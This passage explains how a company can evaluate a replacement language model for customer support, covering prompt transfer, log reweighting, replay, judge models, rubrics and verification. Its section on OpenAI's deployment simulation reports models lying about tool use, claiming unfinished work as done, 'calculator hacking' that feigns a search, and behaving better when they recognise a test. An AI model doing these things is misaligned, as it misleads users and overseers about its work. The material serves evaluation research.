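Of several experiments on how well prompts transfer between models, the clearest comparison is in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), which turned four models' reasoning into written advice. Advice from a model's own reasoning raised its score by an average of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for advice from another model's reasoning. A candidate running on a prompt written for another model might therefore score about two points lower than it could,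 which is most of the three-point lead in the running example. The difference between the two kinds of advice varied by task, from under one point to over four.

Other results are less consistent. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 combinations in which one model solved chess puzzles using a prompt optimised for another. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 14.5% to 17.6% with a prompt optimised for a weaker model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested borrowed prompts on logical inference between sentences. They mostly made no difference or did harm, with an average change of -1.4%, though the models still gave the same answer as before on about 90% of the questions.

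Heavily trimmed prompts may be more likely to fail when the model changes. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts to a minimum and found that most of the shortened prompts still worked on other models, but one trimmed for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five others. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that there is only weak agreement between models on which prompts are best, and that the best templates may not transfer even within one model family.

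Commey found that adding generic, harmless-looking rules to the end of the user's message reduced how often Qwen 2.5 met the requirements for citing its sources, from 26 of 30 cases to 9. Stricter instructions about output format helped both tested models extract data. The models were small and older, and each task had only 30 cases, so the drop may not be the same size in a current product.

Since the effect can go either way, the company can't correct for it by adding a standard allowance to the candidate's score. It should first decide what it wants to know. If the current model retires in two weeks and nobody has time to rewrite the prompt, the company needs to know how the candidate performs with the existing one. If it is choosing a model to build on for the next year, it should tune each model's prompt the same amount.

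Running the candidate with the old prompt first takes little work, and if the candidate does well enough, the company can switch without rewriting the prompt. If it does badly, the company should try a revised prompt before rejecting the model. The final score then reflects both the model and the revised prompt, so the company can't attribute the whole difference to the model.

### Why reweighting the stored answers fails

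The company already has 400 stored answers with verdicts. Instead of running the candidate, it might try to estimate the candidate's pass rate from those, by giving more weight to answers that the candidate would have been likely to write. The weight of a stored answer would be

w = P_candidate(answer | request) / P_current(answer | request),

which is the probability that the candidate gives this answer to this request, divided by the probability that the current model does. The estimated pass rate is the average of w × y over the stored answers, where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. It resembles the earlier correction for oversampled deletion requests, with answers in place of tickets.

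Reweighting the stored answers works well when only a few answers are possible. Suppose 400 tickets all belong to the returns department. The current model sends 320 of them to billing and 80 to returns, and the candidate would choose each department half the time. The wrong answers get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and the right ones 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is then (320 × 0.625 × 0 + 80 × 2.5 × 1) / 400 = 50%, which is the candidate's true pass rate.

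A written reply is a long series of such choices. A model writes it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The ratios multiply too. If the candidate is 3% less likely than the current model to choose each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is

0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002.

If it is 3% more likely to choose each one, the weight is

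1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 369.

The second answer counts more than 160,000 times as much as the first, although the two models hardly differ on any single token. If one of the 400 answers had the large weight and the rest had the small one, the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether that one answer was good.

Better behaved weights also can't help when the candidate usually writes a kind of answer that the current model almost never gives, because the log then contains very few such answers to reweight. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) argue in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that this makes reweighting impractical for open-ended text, and their own reweighted estimates ranked systems no better than chance. The method may still work for short outputs or nearly identical models. They also note that reweighting was meant for cases where nobody can run the new system. Running a language model on old requests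 is cheap, but having people grade the answers is expensive.

Replay was originally a way to evaluate new systems without running them on live users. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed it in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* for Yahoo's front page, which highlighted one news article at a time. The log recorded whether a visitor clicked on the article shown, but not whether they would have clicked on another. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed some visitors articles chosen at random from a pool of about 20, and recorded about 40 million events.

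To test a new selection rule, the researchers kept only the events in this log where the rule would have chosen the article the visitor saw. Because the original choice was random, these events are a fair sample of what the rule would have encountered in live use. The researchers found that the resulting click rates were very close every day to those of a rule that was serving visitors at the time.

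With K articles to choose from, the method discards (K-1)/K of the log. For Yahoo that was 19 events in 20, which left about two million events. A model can word a support reply in so many ways that the candidate will almost never reproduce the stored one exactly, so a company using this method would have to discard nearly all of its log. Instead, it runs the candidate on every ticket and gets new answers. Each event that Li and colleagues kept came with a real visitor's reaction, but no customer has seen the candidate's answers, so the company has to ask a judge to assess them.

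The Yahoo researchers decided against simulating visitors because a simulator introduces the biases of whoever builds it. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), which sketched the replay method earlier, raises the same objection. The objection applies equally to today's simulated customers and tools.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI has checked its replays, a method it calls Deployment Simulation, against what happened after release. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the unreleased model's replies, and judge models count the known kinds. These counts serve as forecasts, and after the release the same judge models examine real conversations with the new model.

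*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tests this on the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using the 1.3 million conversations described earlier. It tracks 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine misconduct, such as lying about tool use or claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Most are rare. In real use, judges found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, and support for extremism in about five.

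The researchers filed forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they improved the simulation, and on 20 April they replaced the forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for the two earlier models were retrospective. The researchers later corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made their own method look worse by comparison.

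#### How well the forecasts did

The earlier comparison of 92% with 54% is based on only 13 cases. The simulation got 12 right, and OpenAI's older test, which reuses prompts from past failures, got seven. The older test covers only harmful content. Three of its six misses were on extremism, where it produced ties because neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation got 20 right and the older test got 16.

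Simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had was more accurate than the old test. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, so their main hypothesis failed (p = 0.66). The no-change forecast was hard to beat because most rates had changed little between the two models. The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

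That split can only be made in hindsight, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. In the published figures, eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of 1.5 or more, and three of those rates then moved in the opposite direction from the forecast. Forecasts of a large change were right about the direction more often than not, but a company couldn't have relied on any single one.

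OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Forecasting no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The researchers accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

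The simulation had done better with calculator hacking when the behaviour first appeared, in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. This was the only new kind of misconduct that they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the result is a single success, and the fault was fairly common.

#### Where the errors came from

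A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users brought different conversations to the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. Apart from chance, any difference between that run and GPT-5.4's real behaviour must come from the simulated environment. If GPT-5.4 behaves differently in the simulation when given GPT-5.2's prefixes instead of its own, the difference must come from the prefixes.

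The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that this remaining error came mainly from generating answers through different software from the live product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Preparing the data can also distort results. In the system card, OpenAI reports an apparent rise in GPT-5.5's fabricated facts and suspects that removing personal details from the data produced false alarms.

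If the current model is still available, a support company can run a version of this check by having that model answer the same 400 tickets again and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones. Suppose the stored answers passed on 320 tickets and the new ones pass on only 300, with 40 tickets going from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time, so something is probably missing from the replay, such as a help article. The company should find it before interpreting the candidate's 332 passes.

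If it can't find the cause, comparing the candidate with the rerun is usually fairer than comparing it with the stored answers, because many faults in the replay will affect both models. OpenAI's forecasts of direction also compare one simulated rate with another. But the faults don't always affect both models equally. For example, a broken search tool lowers the score more for a model that searches often.

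#### Recognising a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave better when they can. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or as a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time, largely because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 also rarely mentioned being tested in the real or simulated conversations.

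This is a strong argument for using real tickets rather than invented ones, but in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had started itself. A candidate takes over from a different model and might detect that the earlier answers don't sound like its own.

#### Public conversations as a substitute

Few organisations have logs like OpenAI's, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often about 64% of the time.

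In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. For each of 18 categories, they ranked the models by how often they misbehaved on WildChat, and again by how often they misbehaved in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks as for the other categories. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the conversations in their sample contain only one or two user messages.

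Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judges used to detect misconduct. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error of misconduct forecasts only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty got much worse. A new support company with no log of its own could use public chats in this way to check roughly how models behave in ordinary conversation, but not how they handle its refund system.

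#### Faults, quality and longer conversations

All of these results concern how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI describes the method as suitable for predicting any property of a model in use, but the study doesn't test it on general quality. An honest and harmless answer can still give the customer the wrong returns address. A company choosing between two models also needs a different level of precision. In the running example, 20% of the current model's answers fail. An error by a factor of 1.5 would put that figure anywhere from 13% to 30%, a range too wide to reveal a three-point difference between the models. Errors may be smaller for common faults than for rare ones, but the study doesn't show this.

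The researchers also report that simulating several turns instead of one didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. This counts against the tianpan.co objection, but again only for the kind of outcome they measured. Whether an answer misrepresents a search depends little on what the user writes next. But the headphones customer's refund may depend on how she responds to the candidate's question about the fault, and a replay that stops after one answer doesn't include her response.

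## The standard: a stored answer, a frontier model's answer or a rubric

A judge model needs a standard for scoring the 800 answers. The company can give it a reference answer to compare with, either taken from the log or newly written by a frontier model. It can also give the judge the help articles or a list of criteria. The same candidate can do well by one standard and badly by another, so "332 passes" means little unless the company says which standard the judge used.

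### What a judge is told and what it returns

A judge's instructions are an ordinary prompt. For the headphones ticket, the prompt might contain the customer's messages, the model's reply, the returns article, the order lookup, the questions to answer and the output format. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes a similar template for Dropbox Dash, a workplace search assistant. The judge receives the user's query, the assistant's answer, any source documents and sometimes a hidden reference answer. It checks whether the answer addresses the query, whether the sources support every factual claim, and whether the text is clear and well formatted.

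The judge returns a score for each question and a short explanation. In the published sample, an answer gets 4 for factual accuracy and 5 for clarity but only 1 for citations, because it cites a source that wasn't among the documents. A single overall grade could have hidden that fault.

The company also has to choose between scoring one answer at a time and comparing two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of language models as judges, examined both methods. To grade a single answer, GPT-4 wrote a brief explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. To compare two answers to the same question, it chose the better one or declared a tie.

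Single scores are easier to reuse, because when another candidate comes out, the company only has to score its 400 answers. But if both models get an 8, the company can't tell which answer was slightly better, and a direct comparison might show it. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since ten models make 45 pairs, and the order and length of the answers can sway the judge. Zheng and colleagues also expected single scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge changes, so a company that replaces its judge should rescore the old answers too.

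GPT-4's comparisons matched those of human labellers, mostly graduate students, 85% of the time, while the labellers matched each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were shown in the opposite order. Including them lowers the figures to 66% and 63%. The labellers were choosing which chat answer they preferred, which is a different task from checking a returns deadline.

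Either method can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. When they told it to solve the problem before grading, the number fell to six, and in one case it copied an arithmetic error from an answer it was checking. When they had it solve the problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, the number fell to three. The sample is tiny and GPT-4 is long out of date, but giving the grader a reference answer is still common.

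### The stored answer

The current model's answer is the easiest reference to get, because the company already has it. A high score then means the candidate's answer is similar to the current model's.

Suppose a customer writes that the lid of her new kettle is cracked and asks for another lid. According to the help article, the shop posts spare lids for free. The current model overlooked this, and its stored answer told her to return the whole kettle. The candidate offers to post a lid. A judge that compares the candidate's answer with the stored one marks it wrong, and would have passed a candidate that repeated the mistake.

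Wrong stored answers can have a large effect on the total score. Suppose that 320 of the 400 stored answers are correct, 80 are wrong, and each ticket has one correct answer. One candidate corrects 40 of the mistakes and changes nothing else, so it gets 360 tickets right. Another keeps all 80 mistakes and adds 40 new ones, so it gets 280 right. Both match the stored answers on 360 tickets and score 90%. A perfect candidate would score 80%, and an exact copy of the current model would score 100%.

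A faulty answer can also score well on similarity. Before using judge models, Kulkarni and colleagues tried standard formulas that measure how much two texts overlap in words or meaning. Some answers scored well even though they cited no source or named files that didn't exist.

A stored answer is a sound reference if a person has confirmed that it is correct and the ticket allows only one answer, as when the task is to pick a department. Otherwise, the company can use similarity to the stored answer to decide which of the candidates' answers to read. In the example above, both candidates differ from the log on 40 tickets, and someone who reads those 40 will quickly see which candidate is better.

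The company can also have a judge compare the new model's answer with the stored one, instead of treating the stored answer as correct. Fireworks AI, which sells access to hosted models, describes doing this with logged airline conversations. For every reply in the log, a new model writes its own reply to the same history, and a judge compares the two without knowing which model wrote which. The average win rate for gpt-oss-120b was 44.4%, where 50% would mean that it was as good as the current model, Kimi K2. With this method, a new answer that offers a free lid can beat a stored answer that has the customer return the kettle, provided the judge has the article about lids.

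Fireworks AI checked its ranking of four models against their scores on a public airline benchmark, and the best and worst models were the same in both. Four models are too few to show much, and the judge was another version of the top-ranked model, Kimi K2.

### A frontier model's fresh answer

The company can instead give a frontier model everything in the log, have it answer the 400 tickets, and use those answers as references. A high score then means the candidate's answers agree with a stronger model's. Any mistakes in the frontier model's answers now count as correct, instead of the current model's mistakes.

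A frontier model's answer can mislead a judge even when it is right. Suppose a customer needs an invoice that shows her tax number. She can download one from her orders page or reply to the order confirmation with the number. The frontier model's answer mentions only the orders page. If the candidate's answer is to reply to the confirmation, a judge that accepts only the reference answer will fail it.

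One remedy is to ask the frontier model for every acceptable answer, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much worse at listing all the correct answers than at judging answers one at a time. In the paper's simplest test, a model received 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either listed all the words that fit or judged individual words. A program worked out the correct list, so no judge's opinion affected the result. The paper scored both tasks by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones.

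| Model | Judging words one at a time | Listing all that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Reasoning, where the model works through the problem before answering, almost removed the gap here. It helped less reliably when the models wrote software tests from a description of what a program should do. That task is closer to support work, because no short rule defines the acceptable answers. Without reasoning, the Qwen2.5 models' tests accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, mostly because the models got the expected results wrong. On a set of 80 problems, reasoning raised the share of correct programs accepted by Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 49% to 79%, but GPT-5.1's share didn't improve.

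Reviewing the list afterwards catches few omissions, because a reviewer can see a wrong entry but has to think of a missing one. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists of synonyms and had models correct them. Two mid-sized models found 71% and 86% of the wrong entries but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. On the word lists, where it could see all 15 words, GPT-5.1 restored 64% of the missing entries. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the lists that had nothing missing, so much of its success may have come from adding words freely.

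They saw the same pattern in a real product, a set of 43,227 school test questions with machine-written answer keys. The faults found in keys for fill-in questions included 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the evaluator that diagnosed the faults repeated only a quarter of its fail verdicts on such questions on a second run.

These results suggest presenting a reference as one good answer and telling the judge to accept others that solve the customer's problem. They don't give an omission rate for support replies, where a judge can recognise a paraphrase. The company can test the instruction to the judge on tickets for which staff have written two or three different correct replies. If the judge rejects any of them, the instruction needs revising. Chen and colleagues similarly discarded every set of software tests that rejected a program known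 to be correct. The remaining sets wrongly rejected 5% or fewer of the other correct programs, compared with more than half before. But only 5% to 39% of the sets passed, and the error rate rose when the programs came from less similar models.

### Tool calls with and without the correct answer

For a model that acts through tools, the reference is a series of calls, such as looking up an order and then cancelling it. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do better when they can see the correct calls. They generated 3,808 business requests, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a correct sequence of two to five calls, and wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each, with the hard versions being vaguer. Five models planned the calls, and six judges scored the plans with and without seeing the correct sequence. Each judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice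 of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered.

A program scored the same plans by comparing them with the correct sequence. The study's main measure, alignment, is

100 × (1 − average difference between the judge's score and the program's).

In one example, a customer asks whether a card payment looks unusual. The plan runs two independent checks, on the amount and the time, in the opposite order from the reference. The program gives 0.33 for order and 1 for the other three scores, while the judge gives 1 for all four. Alignment is (0.33 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 83%, although the judge was arguably right that the order didn't matter.

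The table averages the published figures over the five planning models. The last row shows what a judge would score by giving every plan full marks, calculated from the share of plans that were right.

| Judge | Easy, without answer | Easy, with answer | Hard, without answer | Hard, with answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 92% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 91% | 78% | 83% |
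| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 87% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 90% | 79% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 85% | 79% | 78% |
| Full marks for every plan | 89% | 89% | 75% | 75% |

On hard requests without the correct answer, the six judges were only two to four points better than a judge that approves everything, so an alignment of 79% is less reassuring than it sounds. This was partly because the instructions told judges to give full marks by default when no correct answer was available. Changing the default to half marks raised alignment by four to six points for the two weakest planning models, but by no more than one point for the other three.

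Seeing the correct calls helped five of the six judges on hard requests and hurt four of them on easy ones. Verma and colleagues attribute the losses to judges relying too heavily on the reference. Their main text describes judges marking down valid plans that differ from the reference, but their case studies show Gemini being too generous. In one, the plan omits the last of three steps, which is to predict a cheese's shelf life, yet Gemini gives it full marks for order when it can see the correct sequence.

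They also gave judges the correct sequence for a different request. Gemini's alignment hardly changed, whereas QwQ's returned to its level without any reference. If Gemini had compared each plan closely with the wrong sequence, it should have failed nearly all of them. It seems to have reacted more to the presence of a reference than to its content. A company can run the same check by swapping references between tickets and seeing whether the scores fall sharply.

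People scored 120 of the hard plans, one person per plan, and agreed with 93% of the program's scores. They were more lenient than the program about extra arguments that a tool allows. Against the human verdicts on those plans, QwQ fell from 83% to 74%, and GPT-OSS-120B came first with 79%. So the best judge depends partly on whether the company wants exact matches or acceptable plans. The requests were synthetic, and nobody executed the plans. A support company also has a less reliable standard to start from, because its log contains the calls the current model made, which may be wrong.

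### The source documents

A judge does not need a reference answer if it checks the reply against the help articles and lookups the model received. A high score means these sources support the reply's claims. Verint used a source-based measure in the migration described earlier.

This standard misleads when the sources are incomplete. Suppose a customer's headphones stop working after six weeks. The search finds the returns article, with its 30-day limit, but misses the article on the two-year guarantee. The candidate replies that it is too late to send them back. The returns article supports that, so the judge passes an answer that wrongly turns the customer away. If the company gave the judge every help article in use that day, the judge might notice the guarantee. But the search caused the mistake, so changing the model won't fix it.

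The check can also fail a good reply. If the candidate correctly explains how to reconnect the headphones to a phone but no article covers this, a strict judge marks the explanation as unsupported. A fully supported reply can still be useless, for example if it quotes the returns policy to someone asking about delivery, so Kulkarni and colleagues ask separately whether the answer addresses the query.

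### A weighted rubric

Here is a short rubric for the original headphones ticket, used to score two replies:

- **Reply 1:** "Yes, you can send the headphones back until 16 March."
- **Reply 2:** "Yes, you have until 16 March. Start the return on your orders page and we'll refund you in full."

| Criterion | Points | Checked by | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms that she can still return them | 4 | Judge | 4 | 4 |
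| Gives 16 March as the last day | 3 | Code | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how to start the return | 2 | Judge | 0 | 2 |
| Has fewer than 60 words | 1 | Code | 1 | 1 |
| Promises a refund | −5 | Judge | 0 | −5 |
| Total | | | 8 | 5 |

A reply's score is its total points divided by the most it can earn, here 10. Reply 1 gets 8/10 = 80%, and reply 2 gets (4 + 3 + 2 + 1 − 5)/10 = 50%. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about pancreatic cancer, uses the same formula.

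Which reply wins depends on the weights. If a reply lost one point instead of five for promising a refund, reply 2 would win by 90% to 80%. When a fault is serious enough, the company can leave it out of the score and fail any reply that has it. Kulkarni and colleagues do this with missing citations. They block any change to their product that leaves citations missing, however well it scores on everything else. They monitor scores for tone and formatting but don't block a change because of them.

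A high rubric score means only that the reply meets the listed criteria, so the score is misleading when the list is incomplete. Suppose a third reply says, "Yes, you have until 16 March. Start the return on your orders page. Postage is free." It scores 100%, but the returns article says customers pay the postage. A general criterion that the reply must not contradict the sources would have caught this error even if nobody had thought of postage.

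### Checks for code and checks for a judge

Checking an answer with code is cheaper than using a judge model and gives the same result every time. Code suits word limits, required formats and phrases that must or mustn't appear. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners built automatic checks for a model that picked out named things, such as companies, from tweets. They preferred code for criteria like word limits and required formats, and a judge model for vaguer ones.

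Code can still check the wrong thing. The practitioners all had a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the symbol and so checked only what the second person wanted. In the headphones rubric, a search for "16 March" would fail a reply that says "March 16th". A search for "refund" would penalise "I can't promise a refund", so that criterion needs a judge.

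### Criteria that change as people read

People often find out what they want from an answer only after reading several. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Two of the nine practitioners they studied began with a rule that everything the model picked out had to be a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs broke it, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Five of the nine reinterpreted a criterion in this way, and the same five wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output.

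Changing the model makes this worse, because a rubric based on the current model's answers covers the current model's faults. If that model never invented discount codes, nobody will have written a criterion against it, and a candidate that invents them loses no points. Shankar and colleagues warn that any change of model may require people to rethink the criteria.

The company should therefore read answers from both models before it settles the rubric. It can hide the models' names and use tickets outside the 400 to avoid writing criteria that suit a favourite. If a new fault turns up during the final scoring, the company should add a criterion for it and rescore all 800 answers, so that later answers aren't held to a stricter standard than earlier ones. It's unclear how much drift changes a final score, because the study followed nine people through one short task and didn't measure this.

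### How well rubric scores match experts

Much of the recent evidence on rubric scoring comes from medicine, where researchers can ask doctors to apply the same criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared judge models with two groups of physicians in China on 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. It scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight, so a judge can't score well by marking everything as met. A stronger model was not automatically a better judge, as GPT-5.1 averaged 0.76 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B averaged 0.78. The benchmark's own judge averaged 0.83.

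The hard cases were often broadly sensible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Support replies raise the same difficulty. If the candidate writes "you have just under a week", a judge has to decide whether that counts as stating the last day.

Models can also write the rubrics. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), model-written rubrics ranked AI-written medical notes, and these rankings agreed with individual clinicians' rankings at least as closely as two clinicians' rankings agreed with each other. Each rubric cost about a thousandth as much as one written by a clinician. But two rubrics can produce the same ranking while rewarding different things. A correct ranking may be enough for a company comparing two models, but it doesn't show what share of the candidate's answers are good.

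A judge's agreement with people also varies between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found close agreement between a judge and people on summaries of clinical records, a fairly narrow task. In another comparison it cites, the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little. The paper recommends checking the judge against physicians on each criterion separately. A support company's judge could likewise be reliable at checking whether a reply explains the next step but not at checking whether it promises a refund.

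Clearer wording doesn't necessarily fix this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Three judges that give the same verdict on a criterion may be misreading it in the same way. The paper also summarises earlier experiments in which good examples, more context and a separate request for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics did worse. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), one of the studies it cites, found that having a model expand the criteria did harm.

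Verma and colleagues got mixed results when they asked a judge model to score each criterion separately instead of giving a free-form verdict. With one pair of judge and planning models, alignment rose by five to seven points. With another pair, it rose by two to four points on easy and medium requests but fell slightly on hard ones.

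## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

Companies that use a judge model assume, usually without saying so, that checking an answer takes less ability than producing one. If that is true, a model can grade work it couldn't do itself, and its scores can guide the switch. A company hardly needs this assumption if the judge is far more capable than both the current model and the candidate, but it does when the candidate is itself a frontier model or when the company picks a small judge to save money.

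The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. The first step of the argument relies on the model being better at checking, and whether it is depends on the task.

### Sudoku, facts, summaries and advice

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing it. A *computational* gap arises when finding a solution takes a long search but confirming it doesn't. To check a filled-in sudoku, a program only has to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9. A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between recognising good writing and producing it, which is hard to measure objectively.

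To measure the factual gap, they asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it answered correctly half the time. When asked whether a given score was right, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because guessing would get half the verdicts right but almost none of the scores. Still, GPT-5.4 clearly recognised many scores it couldn't recall. If two people gave different scores for a game and one was right, it would accept only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2% of the time.

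The gap seems to come from how models learn. Davidson and colleagues trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could state the facts, and they retained this ability better than the ability to state the facts when later trained on other material. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one too.

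Frontier models had the same problem, to a lesser degree, with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A judge that relies on memory might similarly accept both a 30-day and a 14-day limit for returns, so it needs the article that applied on the day. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. In smaller versions of the models, the ability to reject false statements fell more than the ability to accept true ones, so a cheaper judge may accept more wrong answers.

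Checking a summary of a long legal document can take nearly as much work as writing it. To confirm that a two-page summary of a 60-page contract has no errors, the judge has to find the clause that supports each sentence. To confirm that the summary omits nothing important, it has to read the whole contract and decide what matters, which is most of the work of summarising. Medical summaries are also hard to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that judges of clinical summaries do poorly at detecting invented content, repetition and incoherence. In some cases they agreed with experts less closely than BERTScore did, a formula that compares the wording of two texts.

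A judge can't fully check some advice when the model gives it. Suppose a customer asks how to store a drill battery over the winter. A model can write a recommendation in seconds, but the customer won't know until spring whether the battery survived. Until then, the judge can only check whether the advice agrees with the manual and sounds plausible. An outcome stored in the log wouldn't establish whether the replacement model's advice works, since it followed the current model's advice.

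### Wei and Wentworth on checking in general

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. It takes engineers years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. He also gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, although anyone can propose one.

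Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a hard competition problem, and good test cases let a programmer check code without reading it. A support company prepares in the same way when it gives the judge the order lookup or a reply that staff have approved.

The essay is mainly about training. Its "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have objective answers that can be checked quickly and reliably. This matters for judges because researchers who test them need to know the right verdicts, so they tend to use such benchmarks. Judges may therefore do worse on open-ended support replies than the published results suggest.

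In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, disputes the claim that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. He thinks the intuition comes from a class of problems called NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving within that class. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it stops. A commenter adds that multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that someone else's number is the product of two primes would require factoring it.

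Some commenters reply that the checker doesn't have to accept everything it receives. If you ask for a program that stops and get one you can't follow, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Others say a solution should come with its proof. A support company can apply both ideas in its product by returning unclear replies to the model and requiring it to cite an article for each claim. Both ideas help less in a replay. A judge that fails every reply it can't follow will penalise a candidate whose correct replies are hard to check. And even when citations support everything a reply states, the reply may have left something out.

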